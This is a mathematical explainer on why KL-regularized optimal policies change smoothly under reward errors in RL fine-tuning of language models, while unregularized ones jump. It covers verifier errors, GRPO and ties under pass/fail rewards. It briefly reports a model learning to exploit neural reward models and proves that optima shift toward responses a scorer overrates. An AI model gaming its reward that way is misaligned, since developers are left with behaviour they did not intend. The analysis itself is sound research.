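# Why KL-regularized optimal policies vary continuously with reward errors and unregularized ones do not

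## The two training objectives and what a reward error is

Developers of language models often finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many training runs also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and training with it is called KL-regularized. Other runs train on the score alone.

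Reward scores contain mistakes. When training includes a KL penalty, a small mistake shifts the best attainable model only slightly, but without the penalty it can change that model completely. Both statements are theorems, and they require a few definitions.

### One prompt, two objectives

We consider a single prompt with finitely many possible responses, as is the case when responses have a maximum length. A policy π gives each response y a probability π(y), and these probabilities sum to one. For a fixed prompt, a language model is such a policy. The reference policy π0 is the fixed model that the penalty measures drift from, usually the one that training starts from. We assume that π0 gives every response a positive probability. A reward r gives each response a number r(y).

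The first objective is the expected reward:

V0(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The second subtracts the penalty, with a weight β > 0, the KL coefficient:

Vβ(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π0)

Setting β to zero in the second gives back the first. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how much more likely π makes the response than π0 does:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

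The KL divergence of π from π0 is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For example, if π0 gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and π gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies changes the result to about 0.51.

Suppose A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. Under V0, the best policy always chooses A and scores 1. Under Vβ with β = 1, the KL penalty for that policy is log 2, so it scores only 0.31, less than π0's 0.5. The policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 scores 0.53. The best policy gives A a probability of about 0.73 and scores 0.62. In general, the best policy is proportional to π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β), as the next section proves. With β = 0.1, it gives A a probability above 99.99%, so the optimal policy can still be nearly deterministic when the penalty is small.

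The ranking of policies depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

### How far a policy moves

KL divergence is awkward for saying how different two policies are, because it is asymmetric and has no upper limit. Total variation distance is easier to read. It is the largest difference in probability that two policies assign to the same set of responses:

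TV(π, π′) = max over sets S of |π(S) − π′(S)| = ½ Σ |π(y) − π′(y)|

The total variation distance between two policies ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no response in common. It is 0.4 for the policies above, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), so switching from one to the other changes the probability of any set of responses by at most 40 percentage points.

Lipschitz continuity is a promise about how a result depends on its input: the output changes by at most a fixed constant L times the change in the input,

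|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L |a − b| for all a and b.

Suppose a rule gives A probability 0.5 + 0.2g, where g is A's reward minus B's and lies between −1 and 1. The rule is Lipschitz with L = 0.2, so an error of 0.1 in g moves the policy by 0.02 in total variation. Being Lipschitz is a stronger property than being continuous. For example, a rule that gives A probability √g, for g between 0 and 1, is continuous, but near zero a change of 0.0001 in g moves the probability by 0.01, which is a hundred times as much, and the ratio is even larger for smaller changes. Continuity guarantees only that the effect of an error shrinks to zero as the error does, while a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the policy can change, so someone who has measured the error can compute a bound on its effect.

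### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or a checking model scores each response, usually as 0 or 1, in place of a model that predicts human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, introduced the name. For its mathematics problems, the checker extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with a stored one. Its RLVR objective already included the KL penalty, as the checker's reward minus β times the KL divergence. A correct response earned 10 rather than 1, and the final 8-billion-parameter model used β = 0.05, which is equivalent to 0.005 for a reward of 1 by the scaling rule above. DeepSeek-AI (2025) used an answer check for mathematics and test cases for code in *DeepSeek-R1*, and avoided neural reward models on these tasks after observing that the model being trained learned to exploit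 them during large-scale training.

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. If 1 response in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If 8 pass, the advantages are +1 for passes and −1 for failures. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't contribute to the update.

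Older methods subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the training loss as a separate term and estimates it from the sampled tokens. The advantages therefore don't include the penalty, and setting its coefficient β to 0 removes the term. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, sampled 64 responses per question, and scored them with a trained reward model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 and sampled 16 responses per question. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many later recipes for reasoning models have no KL term.

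These runs differ from the formula for Vβ in two ways. First, GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. When half the group passes, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The factor is larger on harder or easier prompts. Second, the reference policy can change during training. DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty limited drift within each 400-step stretch but not over the whole run. The theory below treats the reference policy π0 as fixed.

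### How a verifier goes wrong

The designer intends the reward r, and the policy actually receives the reward r̃. With pass/fail scoring, the verifier can err by accepting a wrong response (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four widely used mathematics checkers and found both false positives and false negatives. One checker compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged from 10,000 upwards. Another checker accepts a correct expression but rejects it when a full stop is added at the end. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures that Xin counted against the default configuration of one library.

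Whether a reward is an error depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that if the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive.

Some reward errors, like the tolerance error above, are the same on every attempt. Thin test suites for code also produce such errors. Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if a weak suite accepts a particular wrong program, it accepts that program every time the model writes it. Many theoretical and experimental treatments assume a milder kind of error, in which the verdict flips at random, independently on each attempt. The difference matters a good deal when measuring how large an error is.

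### Three senses of a small error

The reward error is the difference d(y) = r̃(y) − r(y), and its span is s = max d − min d. The span is a better measure of the error than the largest value of |d|, because an error that is the same for every response doesn't change how either objective ranks policies. For example, if r̃ scores every response 0.1 too high, every policy's expected reward rises by 0.1 and the span is zero.

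A learned reward model with fine-grained scores could have an error that is small on every response. If no score is off by more than ε in either direction, the span of the error is at most 2ε. A fixed pass/fail verdict cannot be off by a small amount, because it is either right or wrong by a full point.

Random flips fit this first sense because the objective depends only on the average reward of each response, and averaging turns occasional full-size mistakes into constant small ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that if the flip rates depend only on whether the response is correct, the average observed reward is a linear function of the true one. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of attempts at any wrong response and rejects 20% of attempts at any correct one. Wrong responses then receive an average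 reward of 0.1 instead of 0, and correct ones receive 0.8 instead of 1. The errors are +0.1 and −0.2, so the span is 0.3, the sum of the two flip rates.

An error can also be small on average under π0, meaning that Σ π0(y)|d(y)| is small. A developer can roughly measure this average by sampling responses from the model before training and checking the verdicts with a better method. Zhang did this with 16 programs per task, flagging those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set.

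Finally, the verdict can be wrong by a whole point, but only on responses that π0 hardly ever produces. Such an error is small on average but large in span. A slight inaccuracy spread over many responses can have the same average, so the average alone doesn't distinguish the two. Three invented cases show how much the measures can differ.

| Reward error | Largest error | Average under π0 | Span s |
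|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.01 too high on half of π0's probability, exact elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Scores 0.2 too high on 5% of π0's probability, exact elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Wrong responses accepted on 0.1% of π0's probability, exact elsewhere | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The last case looks best in a test on sampled responses and has by far the largest span. It is also the most fragile, because the average in the third column is taken under π0, and training changes the policy. A policy that moved all its probability onto the wrongly accepted responses would have an average error of 1. Gupta and Joshi criticize the empirical literature on similar grounds. They say that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, while the outputs a verifier checks during training keep changing.

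### If the reward is slightly wrong, how different is the best policy?

The question is how large the total variation distance between the best policy for r and the best policy for r̃ can be, given the size of d in one of these three senses. For V0, several policies may tie for best, so there may be no single best policy.

The question concerns the optimal policy, the one that scores highest on the training objective among all distributions over responses. A trained network may not reach it, because training stops after a limited number of steps, GRPO uses only the responses it samples, and one set of weights must serve every prompt. The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the set of all distributions from the smaller family that a given network can represent, and considers it typical in practice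 for that family to lack the ideal target.

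## Proof that the KL-regularized optimum moves smoothly

With a KL penalty, the best policy has an explicit formula, and comparing that formula for two rewards gives most of the results below. Let

p(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The number Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A function of this shape is a softmax, so p is the softmax optimum. To see that p is the best policy, take any policy q and expand the logarithm of its ratio to p:

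log( q(y) / p(y) ) = log( q(y) / π0(y) ) − r(y)/β + log Z

Now average both sides over responses drawn from q. The left side becomes KL(q‖p). The first two terms on the right become KL(q‖π0) minus the expected reward divided by β, which is −Vβ(q)/β. Rearranging gives

Vβ(q) = β [ log Z − KL(q‖p) ]

Only the KL term depends on q. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the unique best policy and its score is β log Z. In the earlier example with β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, Z is about 1.86 and log Z is 0.62, which matches the score found there. Any other policy q scores exactly β KL(q‖p) lower. Dymetman points out that the best policy within a restricted family, such as the policies that one network can represent, is therefore the one with the smallest KL(q‖p).

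### A bound for every response

Suppose the policy receives r̃ = r + d instead of r. Let p̃ be the softmax optimum for r̃, and Z̃ its normalizing constant. Dividing the formula for p̃ by the formula for p cancels the reference policy:

p̃(y) / p(y) = exp(d(y)/β) · Z / Z̃

The ratio of the constants is an average, because Z̃/Z = Σ p(y) exp(d(y)/β). An average lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it, so log(Z̃/Z) lies between min d/β and max d/β. The number d(y)/β lies in the same interval, whose length is s/β. Two numbers in that interval can differ by at most its length, so

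| log( p̃(y) / p(y) ) | ≤ s/β for every response y.

If the span s is 0.02 and β is 0.1, the error multiplies each response's probability by a factor between about 0.82 and e^0.2, or about 1.22. Because the bound limits ratios, a response with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 1.22 in a million. The same limits apply to the total probability of any set of responses, such as all those that contain a given kind of mistake, because they apply to every member of the set.

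The span appears here, rather than the largest error, because adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by exp(c/β), and the two factors cancel. Each prompt has its own Z, so the constant can differ between prompts. If a scorer rates every response 0.1 too high on one problem and 0.3 too low on another, its errors have a span of zero on both problems and the optimum doesn't change.

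### A bound on total variation

The log-ratio bound is useful for rare responses, but it doesn't immediately show how much probability can move in total. The sharp answer is

TV(p, p̃) ≤ tanh( s / (4β) )

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh x, is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large, so the bound never exceeds the largest possible distance.

Let S be the set of responses that are more likely under p̃ than under p. No other set has a larger difference in probability, so the total variation distance is p̃(S) − p(S). The odds of S are its probability divided by the probability of everything outside it. The error multiplies the weight of each response in S by at most exp(max d/β), and the weight of each response outside S by at least exp(min d/β). The odds therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(s/β), and the log-odds rise by at most h = s/β.

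What remains is to find how much a rise of h in the log-odds can change a probability. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). If the log-odds rise from m − h/2 to m + h/2, the probability rises by

sinh(h/2) / ( cosh(m) + cosh(h/2) )

Cosh is smallest at zero, so the increase is largest when m = 0, where the log-odds move from −h/2 to +h/2. The expression then equals tanh(h/4), and substituting h = s/β gives the bound. If the log-odds rise by less than h, this maximum is smaller.

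Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove this inequality for any two probability distributions, including those over infinitely many outcomes. They measure distance with the Hilbert metric, which is the span of the log-ratio between the two distributions. For the two softmax optima, this distance is exactly s/β. The best earlier general bound they cite is 0.91 times the Hilbert distance, which for small errors is almost four times as large as the sharp bound.

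Since tanh x is at most x for positive x, and the span is at most twice the largest error, simpler bounds follow:

TV(p, p̃) ≤ s/(4β) ≤ max|d|/(2β)

The softmax optimum is therefore Lipschitz in the reward, with constant 1/(4β) if we measure the error by its span and 1/(2β) if we measure it by its largest absolute value. Published constants differ mainly because authors measure the change in different ways. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a study of how optimal policies depend on rewards, proves the bound that uses the largest error. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) uses the span, which ignores constant shifts in the reward and so halves the Lipschitz constant. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) measures the input and output with the same norm and obtains 1/(2β) in the notation used here, so no single response's probability changes by more than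 max|d|/(2β). Nair also proves that no smaller constant is possible and lists nine earlier papers that assumed a value twice as large.

How much the bound restricts the policy depends on the ratio of s to β. With β = 0.1, the three invented errors from the previous section, which have spans of 0.01, 0.2 and 1, give bounds of 0.025, 0.46 and 0.99. The first bound keeps the change in the policy small. The last, for wrong responses that the verifier accepts outright, allows almost any change.

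A developer who cares about one particular set of responses can get a tighter bound than the general one. Cohen and Fausti also compute the largest change for a set whose probability is known. If the set has a probability of 1% under p, and s equals β, its probability under p̃ is at most 2.7%. The general bound would allow a rise of 24 percentage points, because it also covers sets whose probability under p is near 50%, which can change the most.

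### Two responses with nearly equal rewards

Suppose π0 gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, β is 0.1, and the intended rewards are 0.50 and 0.49. Errors of −0.01 and +0.01, which have a span of 0.02, swap the rewards, so the policy receives 0.49 and 0.50.

Under the intended reward, the softmax optimum gives the first response a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52.5%. Under the mistaken reward, it gives 47.5%. The distance between the two policies is exactly tanh(0.02/0.4), or about 0.05, so this example attains the bound. It does so because the log-odds of the first response move from +0.1 to −0.1, which is the symmetric case in the proof. The same construction works for every s and β, using two responses that are equally likely under π0 and have rewards that differ by s/2, then swapping those rewards. No bound that depends only on s and β can therefore be tighter.

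The effect of the same swap grows quickly as β shrinks.

| β | First response, intended reward | First response, mistaken reward | Total variation distance | Simple bound s/(4β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.9999 | 5 |

With β = 0.001, a reward error of 0.01 reverses the policy almost completely, and the simple bound is useless because it exceeds 1, which no distance can. This coefficient is realistic, since DeepSeek-AI used it for R1-Zero and Xu used it in the training runs that accompany the theory.

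The policy still moves continuously at β = 0.001, but most of the change happens within a very narrow range of reward differences. As the difference between the two rewards goes from +0.003 to −0.003, the probability of the first response falls from 95% to 5%, passing through every value in between. If the rewards differed by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, swapping them would again move the probability from 52.5% to 47.5%. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the reward must therefore be a hundred times more accurate to give the same guarantee.

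A larger β reduces the reward the policy earns. With β = 0.1, the optimum picks the better response only slightly more often than the worse one, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Xu describes this as a tradeoff in which the policy gains stability by spreading probability over responses of nearly equal value, but gives up some reward.

### Which behaviours the error changes

Developers often care about a specific quantity, such as the length of the response or whether it includes a citation. Call this quantity f(y). To see how an error affects its average, introduce the error gradually by giving the policy the reward r + t·d and letting t grow from 0 to 1. At each stage there is a softmax optimum, and the normalizing constant's logarithm grows at a rate equal to the average of d under that optimum, divided by β. The log-probability of a response y therefore changes at the rate

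( d(y) − average of d ) / β

Responses that the scorer overrates by more than the average gain probability, and the others lose it. Multiplying by the response's probability and by f(y), and then summing over all responses, gives the rate at which the average of f changes:

rate of change of the average of f = Cov(f, d) / β

Under the current optimum, the covariance is the average product of the deviations of f and d from their means. Nair uses the same result as a matrix of the derivatives of each probability with respect to each reward.

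For example, suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.01, and their correlation is 0.5. Their covariance is then 1.5, so with β = 0.1, the average length initially rises at a rate of 15 tokens per full error added. An equally large error uncorrelated with length would initially leave the average length unchanged, though it might change many other features of the responses. The rate is exact only at the start, because the covariance changes as the policy does.

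The formula also shows how an error affects the reward itself. If f is the intended reward r, the average intended reward falls when the covariance of r and d is negative, meaning that the scorer tends to overrate worse responses. If f is the error d, the covariance becomes the variance of d, which is never negative. The optimum therefore always shifts toward responses that the scorer overrates. Nair's results show that the average error rises by at least 2β times the sum of the squared changes in probability. A KL penalty can limit this shift but cannot reverse it.

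The covariance of two quantities is at most a quarter of the product of their spans, so the average of f moves by at most s/(4β) times the span of f over the whole change from r to r̃. For example, if no response is longer than 2,000 tokens, s = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the average length changes by at most 100 tokens.

### Why the penalty makes the optimum stable

These results follow from strong concavity, a more general property than the softmax formula. The KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave, which means that a policy's score falls below the maximum by at least a fixed multiple of its squared distance from the best policy. The objective therefore has only one maximizer. Because the reward enters the objective linearly, a small change in the reward cannot move that maximizer far.

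For the KL penalty, the identity at the start of this section gives the shortfall exactly. Under r, the policy p̃ scores β KL(p̃‖p) less than p. Under r̃, the policy p scores β KL(p‖p̃) less than p̃. Adding the two shortfalls cancels the penalties and the intended rewards, and leaves only the error:

Σ ( p̃(y) − p(y) ) d(y) = β [ KL(p̃‖p) + KL(p‖p̃) ]

By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance, so the right side is at least 4β TV². The left side is at most s · TV, because moving one unit of probability between responses changes the average of d by at most its span, s. Dividing by 4β TV gives TV ≤ s/(4β), the same constant as before. This proof doesn't use the exponential formula for p, so it extends to other strongly convex penalties, with a constant that depends on the penalty.

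Convex duality is another way to describe the same fact. The best attainable score, β log Z, is a function of the rewards, and its derivative with respect to the reward of y is p(y), so the optimal policy is the gradient of the best score. This gradient is Lipschitz exactly when the penalty is strongly convex, by a theorem of convex analysis. Without a penalty, the best score is the largest reward, and its graph has a corner wherever two responses tie for the largest reward.

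*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) uses this duality to interpret the penalty as an adversary that changes the rewards. In the notation used here, the adversary's worst-case change subtracts β log(π(y)/π0(y)) from the reward of each response y, an amount that grows as the policy raises the response's probability above π0(y). At the softmax optimum, every response has the same changed reward, β log Z, so moving probability from one response to another cannot increase the expected changed reward.

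### Responses written one token at a time

So far the policy has chosen a whole response at once. But a language model chooses one token at a time, and reinforcement learning theory usually treats this as a many-step decision problem. Each step has a state x, here the prompt and the tokens written so far, and an action a, here the next token. Each step may give a reward R(x, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

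Xu proves a Lipschitz bound for this setting in Proposition 4.7. The objective has an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, with a weight α. If two reward functions differ by at most ε at every step, the optimal policies in any given state satisfy

TV ≤ ε / ( 2α(1 − γ) )

Xu also allows several reward models, which the policy combines with fixed weights that sum to one. The combined reward then differs by no more than the largest difference in any one model, so ε can be that largest difference.

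The proof first bounds the effect of the error on values, and then applies the softmax bound. Let Q(x, a) be the value of taking action a in state x and acting optimally from then on, including future entropy bonuses. It satisfies the soft Bellman equation

Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ · average over x′ of [ α log Σ exp( Q(x′, a′)/α ) ]

where x′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The expression in square brackets is a smoothed version of the maximum. If every Q value in it changes by at most some amount, the expression changes by at most that amount, for any α. Let D be the largest difference between the Q values for the two rewards. The rewards contribute at most ε to it, and the next step's values contribute at most γD, so D ≤ ε + γD. Rearranging gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). This is what contraction means here: each step further into the future adds a smaller share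 of the error, and the total stays finite.

The optimal policy in state x is a softmax of Q(x, a)/α, so the one-step bound applies with D as the largest error and gives ε/(2α(1 − γ)). The weight α matters only in this last step, as *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* also notes for its version of the proof. With γ = 0.99, the many-step constant is 100 times the one-step constant.

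Xu states the proposition for an entropy bonus and describes the KL penalty separately, as a way of breaking ties in favour of the base model. The same bound nevertheless holds for the penalty. In any state,

−β KL(π‖π0) = β × entropy of π + β Σ π(a|x) log π0(a|x)

A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with α = β, plus an extra reward of β log π0(a|x) for each action. The extra reward is finite because π0 gives every token a positive probability. It is the same under the intended and the mistaken reward, so it cancels in their difference, and the constant becomes 1/(2β(1 − γ)). *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) derives the matching form of the optimum for a penalty relative to a fixed reference distribution, namely the reference multiplied by an exponential of the action's value. It also uses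 the fact that a constant added to all the values in one state cancels, as it does for whole responses.

Xu's constant contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) to cover errors that can recur at every step without end. The constant is infinite for the language-model objective Vβ, which has no discount (γ = 1). But a verifier usually gives one score to a finished response, and for such rewards the total variation bound proved above applies, because it treats the complete response as a single choice. That bound doesn't depend on length, so an error with a span of 0.02 has the same bound for an answer of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand.

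When the only reward comes at the end, the next-token probabilities after any partial response also differ by at most tanh(s/(4β)). *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses a KL-regularized Bellman recursion with a fixed number of steps and no discount, and notes that its softmax solution avoids the discontinuities and tie-breaking of choosing only the best action. In this case, the recursion works backwards from the final score, at each step replacing the values of the possible continuations with their smoothed maximum, weighted by π0. This operation cannot increase the span of the error, and no new error enters along the way.

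The log-ratios of the individual tokens add up to the log-ratio of the complete response, which never exceeds s/β, even if the response has a thousand tokens. A large shift at one token therefore leaves less room for shifts in the same direction at the others. Length matters only if the scorer makes separate errors along the way. If it scores each of 1,000 tokens and is off by up to 0.001 each time, the errors can add up to 1 in either direction, and the span for the whole response can reach 2.

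## Why the unregularized optimum jumps, and why pass/fail rewards sit at the jump

Every bound in the previous section has β in the denominator, so none of them applies when β is zero. The score V0 is an average, and an average can equal the highest reward only if every response in it has that reward. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which makes it an argmax optimum. There is only one such policy if a single response scores highest, but if A and B tie for the highest reward, then always choosing A, always choosing B, and every mixture of the two are all optimal.

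### When the best response has a clear lead

Suppose one response y* beats every other by at least g. Under the mistaken reward, its lead over any other response y is

r̃(y*) − r̃(y) = [ r(y*) − r(y) ] + [ d(y*) − d(y) ] ≥ g − s

If s is smaller than g, y* still leads and the unregularized optimal policy doesn't change, but the softmax optimum does. In the earlier pair of responses, with rewards 0.50 and 0.49, errors of −0.004 and +0.004 shrink the lead from 0.01 to 0.002. The argmax optimum still always chooses the first response, but with β = 0.01, the softmax optimum's probability of choosing it falls from 73% to 55%.

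The optimal policy can change once s reaches g. Errors of −0.005 on the first response and +0.005 on the second produce a tie, and slightly larger errors make the second response the only best choice. Errors of magnitude 0.0049 and 0.0051 therefore lead to policies with no response in common, at a total variation distance of 1. The two magnitudes can be arbitrarily close together while the distance stays at 1, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

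The inequality also covers ties. If several responses share the highest reward and beat the rest by at least g, an error with s below g cannot make any other response best. But the tied responses have equal intended rewards, so the error alone ranks them. The new optimum puts all its probability on the tied responses that the scorer overrates most, or underrates least, whether the error is 0.1 or one part in a trillion.

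### What Berge's theorem allows

Claude Berge's 1959 maximum theorem describes this pattern for a wide class of optimization problems. The version needed here applies when we maximize a continuous function over a fixed compact set (closed and bounded, in ordinary space) and the function depends continuously on a parameter, here the reward. It guarantees that the maximum value is continuous in the parameter and that the set of maximizers is upper hemicontinuous.

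For policies, upper hemicontinuity means that if a sequence of rewards approaches r, and optimal policies for those rewards approach some policy π, then π is optimal for r. This is true because each policy in the sequence scores at least as well as any other policy under its own reward, and this inequality still holds in the limit.

The theorem does not guarantee the converse, lower hemicontinuity, which would require every optimal policy for r to be the limit of optimal policies for the nearby rewards. Suppose A and B have reward 1 and C has reward 0, and we add 1/n to A's reward. For every n, always choosing A is the only optimal policy. Always choosing B is also optimal for the original rewards, but the optimal policies for the nearby rewards do not converge to it as n grows.

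The set of best responses can therefore shrink suddenly when the reward moves off a tie, but a small error cannot add a response that was far from optimal. Any response that is best under r̃ must be within s of the best under r. In the example, C cannot become best until the error's span reaches 1. Moving from a near-tie to an exact tie adds a response to the set, but that response was already nearly optimal.

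Xu applies the theorem to responses written one token at a time. The reward determines the value of each possible next token, the values determine the set of best tokens, and the policy picks from that set. The values are Lipschitz in the reward even without regularization, with the same constant 1/(1 − γ) as the soft values in the previous section, so the instability comes entirely from picking the best token.

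### Continuity with one best action, jumps with several

Xu's Theorem 2.7 shows that if every reward function near R0 gives each state exactly one best action, the policy that takes this action is continuous at R0. The proof uses Berge's theorem and the fact that when an upper hemicontinuous set always has exactly one member, that member varies continuously.

Xu takes this to mean that small adjustments to the reward make only minor changes to the text. The conclusion is stronger for a language model. Its vocabulary is finite, so the best token cannot change gradually, and continuity means that it stays the same. If the best token's value exceeds the next best by g in every state, per-step reward errors of at most ε leave the best token unchanged as long as 2ε/(1 − γ) is below g. With γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, this holds for ε below 0.0005.

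Proposition 2.9 covers the case where two or more actions tie for best in some state and the policy always picks one of them, say a1. Xu raises the value of another tied action, a2, by ε and solves the Bellman equation backwards for a reward function that produces these values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, but a2 is now the only best action, so the policy must switch to it. When each complete response gets a single score, adding ε to another tied response's reward is enough. Xu also extends the result to several reward models with fixed weights by making the same small change to each.

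A policy that randomizes over the tied actions jumps too, as Proposition 2.10 shows. If m actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 1/m, the same tiny bonus moves all the probability onto one of them. The other m − 1 actions each lose 1/m, so the total variation distance is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand.

### No tie-breaking rule removes the jump

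No rule for choosing among tied responses can avoid the jump if it always picks a single response. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) proves that a continuous deterministic policy takes the same action in every state if the state space is connected and the actions are discrete. The lemma concerns changes of state, but the argument also applies to changes of reward, because any reward function can be turned into any other along a straight line. A rule that varied continuously with the reward would therefore have to pick the same response for every reward function, including those that give that response the lowest reward.

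Rules that randomize among tied responses also jump. If m responses tie for the highest reward, at least one of them has probability 1/m or less under whatever policy the rule chooses. If that response then gets a tiny bonus, every optimal policy must choose it with certainty, so its probability jumps by at least (m − 1)/m. Choosing uniformly, as in Xu's proposition, therefore makes the worst jump as small as possible.

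### Exact ties are rare, except with pass/fail rewards

These jumps would matter little if ties were rare, and for most real-valued rewards they are. If a learned reward model scores each response to many decimal places, two responses will almost never share the top score exactly. In theory, the optimum is then stable under small enough errors, although the errors may have to be very small when thousands of good responses have nearly equal scores.

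A pass/fail reward, by contrast, gives every accepted response the same score, 1. If a correct mathematical solution has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, those choices give 2^20, or about a million, responses that all tie. Xu notes that individual tokens tie too, since many next tokens can still lead to a correct answer and so have the same maximum value.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a study of calibration in RLVR, derives the same tie from the general conditions for a constrained optimum. Any distribution over correct responses satisfies these conditions, including one at a corner of the set of policies, which puts all its probability on one response. This proves that V0 permits mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs, though the paper presents it as a proof of collapse itself. A policy that spreads its probability over all the correct responses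 scores just as well, so something other than the objective has to explain why training would end at a corner.

Pass/fail rewards do have one stable feature. Accepted responses lead rejected ones by a full point, so an error with a span below 1 cannot make a rejected response best. It can only select among the accepted ones. (A wrong verdict on a single response already has a span of 1, so this protection doesn't extend to it.)

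Such small errors can easily arise. Suppose a checker times out on 1% of its attempts at long correct solutions and never on short ones. Long correct solutions then earn 0.99 on average and short ones earn 1. Without a KL penalty, every optimal policy assigns zero probability to long solutions on any problem that has a short correct one. With β = 0.1, the same error moves the softmax optimum by at most 0.025 in total variation.

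### Length penalties and format bonuses as tie-breakers

Developers can also break ties on purpose. In Xu's example, a model can answer a question correctly in either free text or JSON. If the reward depends only on correctness, both formats are optimal. Adding any bonus for JSON, however small, makes the correct JSON answers the only optimal ones. Xu suggests that this explains why a model's style can change abruptly rather than gradually. Likewise, with any length penalty, only the shortest correct responses are optimal.

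One of Xu's case studies is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck for controlling how long a model reasons. The prompt states a target length, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses the target. The models learned to follow the target. At every length budget tested, they also answered more questions correctly than a baseline with a hard token limit. Xu counts this as a useful policy jump.

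The penalty in that experiment can be large, however. A correct response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. One that misses by more than 3,333 tokens scores below zero, and so below a wrong answer of exactly the target length. An added reward is purely a tie-breaker only if its range is smaller than the gap in reward between correct and wrong responses. Otherwise, it can change which answers the policy gives as well as how it writes them.

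Without a tie-breaker, the reward constrains only correctness. Xu connects this to results by Fu and colleagues, who measured how well models follow instructions about format, length or language on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, one 7-billion-parameter model gave correct answers 28% of the time, up from 14%, but met every instruction in 10% of its responses, down from 16%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

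These results are consistent with a tie but don't follow from one, because a policy that answers correctly and follows every instruction is also optimal for a correctness reward. V0 doesn't include effort, so it can't explain why the policy would take what Xu calls the path of least resistance. If training favours shortcuts, the preference must come from the starting model or the optimization procedure.

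### The limit of a shrinking penalty

A KL penalty, however small, does choose among the accepted responses. Let a be the total probability that π0 gives to accepted responses. For a pass/fail reward, the softmax optimum multiplies the weight of each of them by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of each rejected response alone. The relative probabilities of accepted responses therefore stay exactly as they were under π0, for every β. Only the split between accepted and rejected changes:

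probability of rejection = (1 − a) / ( 1 − a + a·exp(1/β) )

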